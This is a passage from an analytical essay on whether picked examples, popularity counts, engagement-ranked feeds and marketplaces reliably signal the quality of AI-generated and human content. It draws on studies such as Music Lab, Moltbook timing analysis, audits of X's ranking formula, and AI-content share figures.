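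Several answers can still help someone who compares their content rather than their style. If three answers give the same drug dose and a fourth gives ten times as much, the disagreement is a reason to look the dose up. A person who simply keeps the clearest and most confident answer doesn't use that information. But comparing the answers won't reveal a mistake that all four make.

### Better pieces that resemble each other

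A choice that improves one user's result can make everyone's results more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some wrote unaided, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Evaluators rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But those stories resembled each other more than the unaided ones, even when writers had several ideas to choose from.

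The experiment did not test picking among finished outputs, and much of the similarity probably came from the shared source of ideas. But picking can add to the similarity. If appeal followed a bell curve and everyone kept the better of two versions by the same standard, the spread in appeal would be 17% smaller among the kept versions than among all the versions. With the best of four, it would be 30% smaller. Traits unrelated to that standard would vary as much as before, and people with different tastes would keep different things. Picking should therefore reduce variety most where tastes agree, for example on easy rhymes.

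### Picked examples as evidence about a model

People often judge what AI systems can do from examples chosen because they were striking. Köbis and Mossink mention a critic who accused The Economist of keeping only the most coherent and funny replies from its interview with GPT-2. Their own subtitle, which refers to evidence that "people cannot differentiate AI-generated from human-written poetry", has a similar problem, because in their second experiment readers failed to tell the difference only when the researchers had picked the poems.

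A recent example is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on their own) that opened in January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. These were a tiny selection from the 226,938 posts that Li (2026) collected over fourteen days in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Many people took the screenshots as signs of what AI systems do when left alone, though it was far from clear that the agents had been. Li cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts ran the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

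Li used timing to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. The agents' software activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li then traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, as four led to accounts with irregular timing, one grew out of the platform's design, and one gave mixed signals.

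Timing is only indirect evidence of human involvement. An agent may post irregularly because of a faulty server, and one that posts regularly may still be following instructions its owner wrote. A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check, because owners had to log their agents in again afterward. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that accounts with irregular timing had attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated particular posts. Signs of human prompting in the text itself, such as promotional language, were unrelated to timing.

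Li's results are good reason not to read the viral posts as spontaneous machine behavior, but they are weaker evidence that public attention favored human-influenced posts. If the six phenomena had started with agents drawn at random from those Li could classify, there would have been a 37% chance that none was autonomous, and about three of the six would have had irregular timing. Even a post that an agent wrote unprompted would be little evidence of what agents usually do. Among 226,938 posts, something that happens once in 50,000 will turn up four or five times, and nobody can tell from a screenshot how rare it was.

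## Does popularity measure quality?

Once an AI output is public, people often see its play count or vote total. Popularity rankings rest on the assumption, described in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, that good items become popular early, which makes them more visible, so more people choose them. This assumption is safest when people judge independently. If they look at the count before they choose, the count partly reflects earlier counts.

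### One market, run eight times

A hit happens only once, so nobody can check whether it would become a hit if the market were run again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same small music market several times. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers.

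The site assigned each visitor at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. They picked songs to hear, rated each one from one to five stars, and could then download it. In the social influence condition, visitors also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this condition into eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world.

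The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition, where listeners didn't know what anyone else had chosen. This shows what this audience liked, and a critic might have ranked the songs differently.

The researchers measured two things. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which compares every pair of songs. If song *i* has a share $m_i$ of the downloads and there are *S* songs, it is

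$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |m_i-m_j|}{2S\sum_k m_k}$$

and runs from 0, when all songs do equally well, to nearly 1, when one song takes everything. For unpredictability they took each song's difference in share between two worlds, averaged it over all pairs of worlds, and then averaged over songs. They compared this with the difference between random halves of the independent group.

In the first of two experiments, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors in the social influence worlds saw them in one column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, the songs' success was more unequal in all eight of these worlds than in the independent condition, and it was less predictable. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the download counts were harder to ignore.

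Quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks.

### How an early lead grows

*Cumulative advantage* is the tendency of an early lead to attract further success. Suppose two equally good songs start with one play each, and every new listener chooses between them with probability proportional to their plays so far. The first listener is equally likely to choose either song. The chosen song then leads 2 to 1, so it has a two-thirds chance of winning the second listener and, if it does, a three-quarters chance of winning the third. Half the time, one song wins all of the first three listeners. It then leads 4 to 1, and its final share of plays will be 80% on average.

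Every final split is equally likely in this example, so in half of the runs one song ends up with at least three times as many plays as the other. If the 1,000 listeners had tossed coins instead, each song would almost always have finished with between 47% and 53% of the plays.

A single vote can influence how real people vote. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some comments on a social news site a first vote. An upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote and raised final ratings by 25% on average. A downvote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it. People therefore have more to gain from upvoting their own work than from downvoting a rival's.

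### When better items recover

An early lead lasts only if people follow the crowd closely enough. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) states that a worse option keeps its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its current share. For the two songs above, that probability equals the current share, so the condition is only just met.

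In his example, 15% of people would choose option A without knowing what others chose, but by chance 95% of the early choices went to A. Suppose people give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's. The next group then picks A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. If that group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75%, so the group after that picks A only 45% of the time. A's early lead wears away even though the crowd influences everyone.

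How long this takes depends heavily on the weight *w* that people give to popularity. In this model, the gap between A's share and its natural 15% shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(1-w)}$, where *n* is the total number of choices so far. After 100 misleading choices, it takes about 420 more choices for B to draw level when *w* is 0.5, and about 390,000 when *w* is 0.9. People may therefore lose interest in both options before the crowd corrects itself.

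The experiments mostly show corrections fast enough to observe. In 2008 Salganik and Watts let two new Music Lab worlds run, then inverted the chart of 48 songs, so that the least popular song appeared at the top with the highest count and the most popular at the bottom with the lowest. Van de Rijt reanalyzed the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had put the worse song ahead, and found that the better song gained ground in every pair before the experiment ended. Among the second half of visitors after the swap, the song that had fallen from first place to last beat the one that replaced it by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

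He also ran a longer experiment, in which 5,068 people chose between pairs of pictures, song fragments and texts. Without popularity counts, 31% to 41% of people chose the less popular option in each pair. Other participants saw invented starting counts that gave this option about 93% of earlier choices. The first hundred participants chose it about half the time, but the better option eventually took the lead in all seven pairs.

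Song rankings in the original Music Lab worlds also moved closer to quality rankings over time. In the first experiment, the average correlation between songs' ranks in a world and their quality ranks rose from 0.63 in the first half of downloads to 0.78 in the second. Independent choices would have given 0.79, so the correction was almost complete. In the second experiment, which ranked songs by popularity, the correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, against 0.75 for independent choices. Van de Rijt describes the correction as close to completion in both experiments, but this seems too generous for the second, where the correlation fell in one world.

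This evidence is about the songs' ranking. A song can still end up with many times the downloads of one that is only slightly worse, as van de Rijt acknowledges, so popularity is better evidence of which item people prefer than of how much they prefer it. The ranking that recovers also reflects only what people prefer when judging alone. If most of them would choose a gripping false story over a dull true one, the same process would put the false story back in the lead after a chance setback.

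### Items that nobody tries

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) splits the Music Lab visitors' behavior into two steps, trying a song and then downloading it. Download counts affected which songs people tried, but once people had listened, the counts made no material difference to whether they downloaded. This helps explain why good songs recovered, and why they needed somebody to play them first.

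van de Rijt tested a version of his experiment in which unpopular options were hard to find. Participants saw only what two randomly drawn predecessors had chosen, and if both had chosen the same thing, the program recorded that choice for them. With a starting share of 93% for the worse option, only about 13% of the first participants would have had a real choice. In two of the seven pairs, the worse option locked in. A feed that shows people little except what is already popular resembles this version more than it resembles Music Lab, where all 48 songs were on the page.

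On real sites, many items never get enough attention to be judged fairly. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) tracked links over two weeks in 2014 on Reddit and Hacker News, where users vote on submissions. He defined quality as the score an article would have received if the site had shown articles in random order and hidden their votes. He estimated it by modeling how votes came in over time, separating the article's own appeal from the effects of its position on the page, its age and its current score. Applied to Music Lab data, the method explained 80% of the variation in how well songs did in the independent condition.

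Quality and final score had rank correlations of between 0.54 and 0.80, depending on the community. Some of that agreement is built in, because both numbers were calculated from the same votes. Stoddard's main caveat is that his method covers only articles that got a reasonable amount of attention. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 appeared in its top ranking. He suggests that popularity has two stages. Many submissions get too little attention to be judged, whatever their quality, and among the rest the better ones tend to become more popular. He also cites a finding that more than half of the popular images on Reddit were reposts. The same picture could get no upvotes the first time it was posted and thousands the second or third time.

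### AI-made animals, songs and videos

*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) repeated the Music Lab design with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, which nobody could have seen before. Social influence again made success more unequal and less predictable. It also led different groups to develop different favorites, so favorites overall could be more varied than if everyone had followed one chart.

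For music, the largest study is observational. Husain and Herremans (2026), in *APEX*, trained a program on about 211,000 Suno and Udio songs to predict from the audio how a song ranked on streams and likes. On roughly 25,000 other songs, its predictions correlated at about 0.35 with the streams score and 0.41 with the likes score. The program's predictions from audio therefore account for about 12% of the variation in the streams score and 17% in the likes score. The rest could come from titles, the makers' followings, promotion, luck, or musical qualities that the program missed.

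The program also predicted five aesthetic scores, for coherence, musicality, memorability, clarity and naturalness, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.75. No person rated these songs; the scores came from another model, which had learned from experts' ratings of other music. One program can often predict another's output from the same audio more easily than it can predict what people will do, so these higher correlations don't show that beauty is easier to detect in audio than popularity.

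Training the program on aesthetics and popularity together did not improve its popularity predictions over training on popularity alone. Husain and Herremans conclude that aesthetics and popularity capture complementary aspects of music. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence, because the program might already have learned what it needed from the audio. The aesthetic scores would then add nothing even if beautiful songs did get more streams.

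In a second test, predicted streams and likes were slightly better than guessing at identifying which of two AI tracks people preferred. The test used 1,259 contests between tracks made from the same prompt. The best classifier using only these predictions scored 0.614, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding predicted aesthetic scores raised this to 0.642, but the gain came from instrumental tracks. For songs with vocals, the score fell from 0.572 to 0.560.

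Husain and Herremans removed songs with zero streams before they began. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means their results describe only songs that somebody had played.

AI-made video offers another way to examine whether popularity measures quality, because uploaders often post the same material more than once. For *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition*, Chowdhury and Chang (2026) collected 2,021 Instagram posts that matched the search terms "anime" and "world cup" between April and mid-August 2026, with about 490 million views in total. All 100 videos in a random sample were AI-generated.

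Uploaders favored a few footballers and fictional worlds, although the tools could have combined any of them. Three franchises, *Blue Lock*, *Naruto* and *One Piece*, accounted for 60.1% of the 672 mentions of anime titles in captions. Kylian Mbappé appeared in 305 videos and Bruno Fernandes in three.

Total attention mostly went to whatever appeared most often. The 253 videos featuring Lionel Messi had the most views, likes and comments in total, but the goalkeeper Vozinha and the midfielder Rayan Cherki, who appeared in far fewer videos, ranked among the highest per video. The rankings of AI tools also differed between totals and per-video averages. Messi's total views partly reflect how many videos of him people had posted, so they don't by themselves show that audiences most wanted him. Averages can also mislead when there are only a handful of videos, because one hit can dominate them.

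Of the 1,548 videos that Chowdhury and Chang could check for reuse, 772 shared visual material with at least one other. They adjusted for the time since posting and the account's number of followers, and found that the second appearance of the same material typically got 29% of the first one's views and 11% of its likes. Third and later appearances got 14% of the first one's views and 4% of its likes.

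If popularity measured only the quality of the material, these figures should have been close to 100%. The shortfall may have causes other than luck. Some viewers will have seen the video already, and Instagram announced in 2024 that it would favor originals when recommending identical content. Later uploads may have come from larger accounts, whose followers may be less attentive. Chowdhury and Chang also counted two videos as sharing material when some of their face images matched, so the later upload was not always an exact copy.

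### What a larger supply does

None of these studies varied the number of items while holding the audience's attention fixed, so what follows is inference.

Suppose listeners can make 100,000 independent judgments of new songs in a week, each a like or a dislike. On average, 50% of listeners would like a given song, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across songs. A platform spreads the judgments evenly across the songs and promotes the ten with the highest share of likes, breaking ties at random.

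| New songs | Judgments per song | Listeners who would like the promoted songs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 52% |

The largest catalog contains the best songs, but its ten highest-ranked songs are barely better than average. With only one judgment per song, about half of all songs have a perfect record, and the platform has no way to rank the better ones among them higher.

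A platform can avoid this by testing songs in stages. If it plays each of 10,000 songs to five people and drops every song that any of them dislikes, about 440 songs remain, and each can receive more than 100 further judgments. The final top ten would please about 77% of listeners, a higher share than with the small catalog. A larger supply can therefore improve what people hear, provided the platform stops testing most songs after a few plays.

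The result is similar in Chujyo and colleagues' model. If consumers have time for ten items and the quality gap is 1, the most they can gain by searching for good items rises from 5 with 20 items to 9.9 with 1,000. Abundance by itself makes searching more worthwhile. It leads to collapse only if it increases the effort of searching by more than the gain, which is quite possible when the extra items are hard to tell apart.

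In staged testing, a song that 75% of listeners would like has only a 24% chance of pleasing five people in a row, so about three quarters of such songs disappear after five plays. A low play count would therefore be almost no evidence that people don't like a song, though a high one would still be good evidence that they do. Five approvals are also easy to get from friends or fake accounts. Even without cheating, a producer who uploads 1,000 songs that each appeal to half of listeners can expect about 31 to pass the first stage by luck.

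## What do engagement-ranked feeds favor?

Most large social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, so how many people see a post depends partly on reactions that haven't happened yet. For each user and each candidate post, a model estimates the chance that the user will like, share, click on or reply to the post, and how long they will spend on it. The ranking program multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

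$$S=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action *k*, or the predicted number of seconds, and $w_k$ is its weight. The predictions come from users' past behavior, but the company chooses the weights, so the weights are the closest thing a feed has to a written selection rule.

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, became the first major platform to publish such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The formula gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X cut the reply weight to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026. Two invented posts show how much this change can matter if the other two weights stay the same.

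| Post | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A taunt aimed at a political party | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0.435 | 0.180 |
| A clear explanation of a new tax rule | 1.5% | 6% | 20% | 0.363 | 0.235 |

The taunt ranks higher under the old weight and the explanation ranks higher under the new one, even though users' predicted reactions don't change. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of X's code, the 2026 formula combines about sixty predictions and adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. The taunt would rank higher again if users were predicted to spend 14 seconds longer on it than on the explanation.

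Some weights are negative, such as the −234 for a predicted report to moderators. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a user will take an action. If a user has a one-in-10,000 chance of reporting a post, its score for that user falls by 0.023, roughly what a 5% chance of a like would add. The −234 weight led people to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, but that would be true only if the weights multiplied counts of reports and likes.

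X adjusts the scores after adding them up. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around 15th place. This last step gives a few unknown posts an early trial, which many songs and links never get. Of a few thousand candidate posts, 35 reach the user's feed. If there are 3,000 candidates, the selection strength is about 2.6, slightly higher than for picking the best of a hundred.

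Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes an X vice president saying that outsiders can run some of the published systems themselves. Slashdot commenters objected that outsiders can't check whether X runs the same code on its own site. Audits avoid this problem by examining what users see.

### Anger, hostility and stated preferences

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) audited Twitter's feed in February 2023, using 806 American participants who visited the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding the page so that participants wouldn't see them before rating them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.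 Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

For each tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. This last answer is their *stated preference*, what they say they want rather than what they engage with. For political tweets, they also rated partisanship, hostility toward a political out-group (the side someone opposes), and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The table shows the main differences from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

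| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group hostility | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
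| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Anger and out-group hostility were already common in the chronological feed, and ranking increased both. The share of political tweets expressing anger rose from 52% in the chronological feed to 62% in the ranked one, and the share expressing out-group hostility rose from 38% to 46%.

Experiments inside Twitter had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones. If the goal is to show users tweets they want, the ranked feed changed a correlated trait, expressed anger, nearly eight times as much as it changed how much users wanted the tweets.

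Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of ordering, since the ranked feed also included tweets from accounts users didn't follow. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their judgments of the tweets' emotions were subjective, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave broadly the same results.

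The researchers then ranked tweets by stated preference. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this new feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in Twitter's feed.

But it achieved this almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side and hostility aimed at the reader's own side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents and the effect on how readers felt about each side stayed about the same. People apparently dislike abuse more when it is aimed at them. Keeping ten tweets out of twenty is weak selection, with a strength of about 0.8, and Twitter's algorithm had already chosen about half of the pool. A platform applying the same rule to thousands of posts might find more civil posts from the other side, or might remove that side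 almost completely.

The gap between engagement and stated preference may exist because the ranking formula counts both approval and argument as interest. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model rated how strongly posts in their feeds expressed each value. Users' values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight match for Republicans.

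Likes and reposts fit people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties, but the correlation for replies was near zero (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), presumably because people often reply in order to disagree. At the time, the formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who replied to posts they disagreed with could be shown more such posts.

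Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. They had value ratings for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. About 65 of these were replies, if replies made up the same share as they did of all engagement in the study (6.8%). Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further and claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the results for likes and reposts don't support this. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher, describes the problem better in the same article, saying people engage "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it".

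### News quality and misinformation

A post's emotional tone doesn't show whether it is accurate, so these audits don't establish how engagement affects accuracy. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) comes closer by analyzing more than 10 million posts from January 2024 that linked to news sites. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Fact-checkers, journalists and academics had rated the quality of the sites.

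The researchers compared posts by the same user so that famous accounts wouldn't distort the result. On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares than the same user's links to better ones. Engagement differed by about 7% between the lowest- and highest-quality sites. The pattern was particularly clear on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so a ranking algorithm can't be the whole explanation. People may prefer to react to news that is novel, negative or moralizing. Much of the gap came from weak engagement with a few well-known outlets, such as The New York Times and Reuters, rather than from unusually high engagement with low-quality sites.

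A 7% difference is small compared with everything else that affects engagement. In the regression, a one standard deviation increase in quality went with a decrease in engagement of about 0.01 standard deviations. If that relationship held among the most engaging posts, even a selection strength of 2.6 would lower average quality by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. High-quality sites had far more links and more total engagement. But site quality is a rough measure of accuracy, and an engagement-ranked feed might favor the least accurate stories from each site without changing the average site rating of its posts.

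Li and Gao look for a cause in X's formula. The formula adds predictions together, so expected likes and reposts can make up for a lack of expected replies and quotes, which take more effort. They call this engagement fungibility. It should help unreliable sources if people react to them quickly but have little to say about them.

The researchers found that, among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes for tweets linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% for tweets linking to mainstream news. They then rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system in a simulation and changed only how it combined predictions. When they cut the scores of posts with few predicted replies and quotes, low-credibility posts lost 5% to 8% of their share of exposure at moderately strict settings.

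Changing the weights alone widened the gap in favor of low-credibility posts in 74% of 2,083 combinations, and X's 2026 weights made no measurable difference. In the simulation, giving likes and reposts no weight at all brought only 7% of the improvement that the stricter rule did.

The study's title overstates this finding. In a sample of 18,884 original tweets, low-credibility posts received on average only a third as many views as high-credibility ones. The simulation therefore explains only why low-credibility posts get somewhat more exposure than they would under a stricter rule. The simulation also depends on a model of how users respond, although that model reproduced the observed split of views between the two groups fairly well.

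In the two studies of X, Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, because the user has to read and write, whereas Epstein and colleagues suspect that it is often a sign of conflict. Both can be right, since mainstream news may draw more replies than dubious news while taunts draw more than either. A high weight on replies could then slightly improve a feed's credibility and also make it more hostile.

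### The case for engagement ranking

Engagement does contain information about what people want. Participants in Milli and colleagues' audit slightly preferred the engagement-ranked feed overall, and likes and reposts matched people's values in Epstein and colleagues' study. Mosleh and colleagues found that conservative news drew more engagement on conservative platforms and liberal news on liberal ones, as we would expect if engagement reflects an audience's tastes. A feed that ignored engagement would lose this information, and surveys could replace only a little of it because few people answer them.

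Platforms also use signals that could capture some of what likes and viewing time miss. X's formula lowers a post's score for predicted mutes, blocks, reports and "not interested" clicks, and its code sometimes places a survey in the twelfth slot of the feed. It is hard to judge from the formula's weights how well these signals work, because that depends on how accurately the model predicts rare actions.

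Studies find harmful content in engagement-ranked feeds more readily than harmful effects on opinions. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) describes two randomized experiments that Guess and colleagues ran around the 2020 US election. In one, Facebook users who received a chronological feed spent less time on the site, gave fewer likes, and saw fewer like-minded sources and more moderate ones. In the other, removing reshared posts reduced time on the site and clicks on partisan news. Neither change significantly altered political attitudes, such as dislike of the opposing party.

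The experiments lasted about three months and changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. Everyone else on Facebook, including the people writing the posts, still had engagement-ranked feeds. The results are therefore good evidence that switching one person's feed for a few months has little effect on that person's politics, but weaker evidence about the effects of changing the ranking for everyone.

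In a model by Germano and colleagues, people with extreme views are more likely to like and share what they agree with. Giving likes and shares more weight than clicks therefore moves extreme items up the ranking. This increases engagement, but people end up reading less accurate news.

Facebook made a change of this kind in 2018. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political news then became more extreme relative to people who didn't. The timing fits the model, but people weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so other events after 2018 may have affected the groups differently.

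### AI-made posts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns posts by people. Milli and colleagues collected tweets less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and the other studies did not separate AI-made posts from the rest. Direct comparisons of AI-made and human-made posts are limited to misleading posts on X and a few experiments with text.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analyzed about 150,000 pairs of posts and notes from Community Notes, the system through which X users add corrections to misleading posts. It sorted the posts into AI-generated images and videos, edited ones, and real ones with misleading captions. A post counted as viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for its month. AI-generated images made up 1.56 times as large a share of viral image posts as of all image posts in the sample. For AI-generated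 videos the ratio was 1.25, while miscaptioned images and videos were slightly underrepresented among viral posts. The AI-generated posts went viral more through likes than through replies and reposts.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), an earlier study, examined 82,076 posts with corrections that users had rated helpful. It also found that AI-made posts were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts. The AI-made posts tended to come from smaller accounts, so large followings don't explain the result. They were also more entertaining and less believable, and fewer of them had a negative tone (61%, compared with 72% of the others).

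Both datasets contain only posts that someone corrected, which could exaggerate the advantage of AI-made posts. Suppose 1% of all misleading posts go viral, whether AI-made or not, and volunteers correct every viral one. If they correct half of the other conventional posts but only a third of the other AI-made ones, the corrected AI-made posts will appear about one and a half times as likely to go viral as the corrected conventional ones. Something like this may be happening, since Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made posts took longer to receive their first note and received fewer notes each.

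Experiments avoid this problem but measure weaker forms of engagement. In *Understanding User Engagement with Cross-Platform Social Media Content*, Aldous, Salminen and colleagues showed 892 people human and GPT-4 captions for the same news videos, without saying which was which. Participants rating Facebook posts preferred the AI caption 60% of the time and said they were more likely to read, like, comment on and share the post. Those rating X posts preferred it 56% of the time, but commenting was the only one of these intentions that clearly increased. On Instagram there was no clear difference in preference or intentions. A news organization made the videos, so the study tested AI captions rather than whole AI-made posts. It also relied on stated intentions, and people don't always do what they say they would.

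*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similarly modest advantage for AI-written donation appeals, which scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on engagement than human-written ones. At that difference, a random AI appeal would outscore a random human one about 56% of the time. AI appeals with false personalization did worse than those with accurate personalization or none.

None of these studies compares ordinary AI-made posts with ordinary human ones in a working feed, but we can infer part of the answer from the formula. Two posts with the same predicted reactions get the same weighted sum whoever made them, so a high reply weight should benefit an AI-written taunt as much as a human one. Evidence from human posts is a less reliable guide to which reactions AI-made posts will get. The flagged AI-made posts were less negative than other misinformation and drew more likes relative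 to other reactions, so appealing pictures may matter more to their success than the anger that Milli and colleagues measured. If so, lowering the reply weight would make a feed less quarrelsome but give such pictures a relative advantage.

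## Do markets, search engines and streaming services filter out weak AI output?

Marketplaces, search engines and streaming services also decide which AI output people meet, and for some of them companies publish two figures worth comparing. One is AI's share of new items, and the other is its share of the resulting plays, sales or search results. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives both for music. CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) gives them for 3D models, which game designers, architects and owners of 3D printers buy ready-made. For online articles, the marketing agency Graphite covers supply in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* and search results in *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*

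| Market | AI's share of new supply | AI's share of attention or money |
|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer, mid-2026 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% of streams |
| 3D models on CGTrader, June 2025 to May 2026 | 17.6% | 2.6% of purchases, 1.1% of revenue |
| English-language articles | 49.9% in early 2026 | 14% of articles ranking in Google Search in June 2025 |

The gaps look like evidence that people and ranking programs reject weak AI output, but data on short videos seem to suggest the opposite. Kapwing, which sells AI-powered video editing software, opened new accounts and counted "AI slop", its term for careless, low-quality AI content distributed mainly to get views. Its *The TikTok AI Slop Report* puts slop at 59% of the first 500 videos on TikTok, and its *AI Slop Report* puts it at 21% on YouTube.

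### New uploads against old catalogs

The table compares new supply with demand for a whole catalog. A song uploaded last week competes for streams with everything the Beatles recorded, and an article from 2015 that still ranks on Google was almost certainly written by a person.

This could explain the whole gap in purchases at CGTrader. The site's supply of models grew by 18.5% over the year. If that figure refers to total listings, then for every 100 models at the start of the year there were 118.5 at the end, and about 3.3 of the 18.5 added were AI-made. The year's AI uploads would then make up about 2.7% of the catalog at the end of the year and 1.5% on average. AI models got 2.6% of purchases, so buyers may have chosen them about as often as expected from their share of the catalog, or more often. CGTrader reports that AI's share of purchases rose from about 1% to 3.5% during the year,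 and interprets this as early adoption. A growing stock of AI models would produce the same rise without any change in buyers' tastes.

This is only a rough check, because new models may sell better than old ones and some AI-made models were probably in the catalog already. A fair test would compare AI-made and human-made models uploaded in the same month. Sales are also rare. Models with realistic, light-responsive materials sell more often than others, but only 18.4% of them ever sell.

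Graphite's comparison has the same problem. Suppose half of the articles Google ranks date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Graphite, AI's share of new articles reached 36% a year after the release and 48% after two years, so AI wrote roughly a third of the articles published between the release and June 2025. If Google ranked articles without regard to whether AI wrote them, AI would then have written about 17% of its results, not far from the 14% Graphite found there.

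Detection errors change the picture again. The detector in Graphite's search study wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. If it made errors at the same rates on the search results, the true share of AI articles was

$$\frac{0.14-0.042}{1-0.042-0.006}\approx 10\%$$

The detector flagged 7% of the articles in first place. The same correction lowers this to about 3%, which would mean that more than half of those flagged articles were written by humans. Google's ranking therefore seems to favor human articles, most clearly at the top, but overall by much less than comparing 14% with 50% suggests.

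Graphite also paired AI and human pages that appeared for the same search, and the human pages tended to rank higher. But the human pages may have come from older sites with better reputations, and Graphite acknowledges that isolating one cause of a ranking is hard. Graphite is an agency that helps companies get traffic from search, so it has an interest in the subject, though not obviously in this result. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* adds that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, the web archive from which Graphite draws its articles, so the supply figure may undercount human writing.

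### Filtering by quality

A quality filter rejects poor items, an origin filter rejects AI-made items, and a fraud filter rejects items that somebody is using to cheat. For example, only the quality filter should reject a dull song by a human band, and only the origin filter should reject a good AI song.

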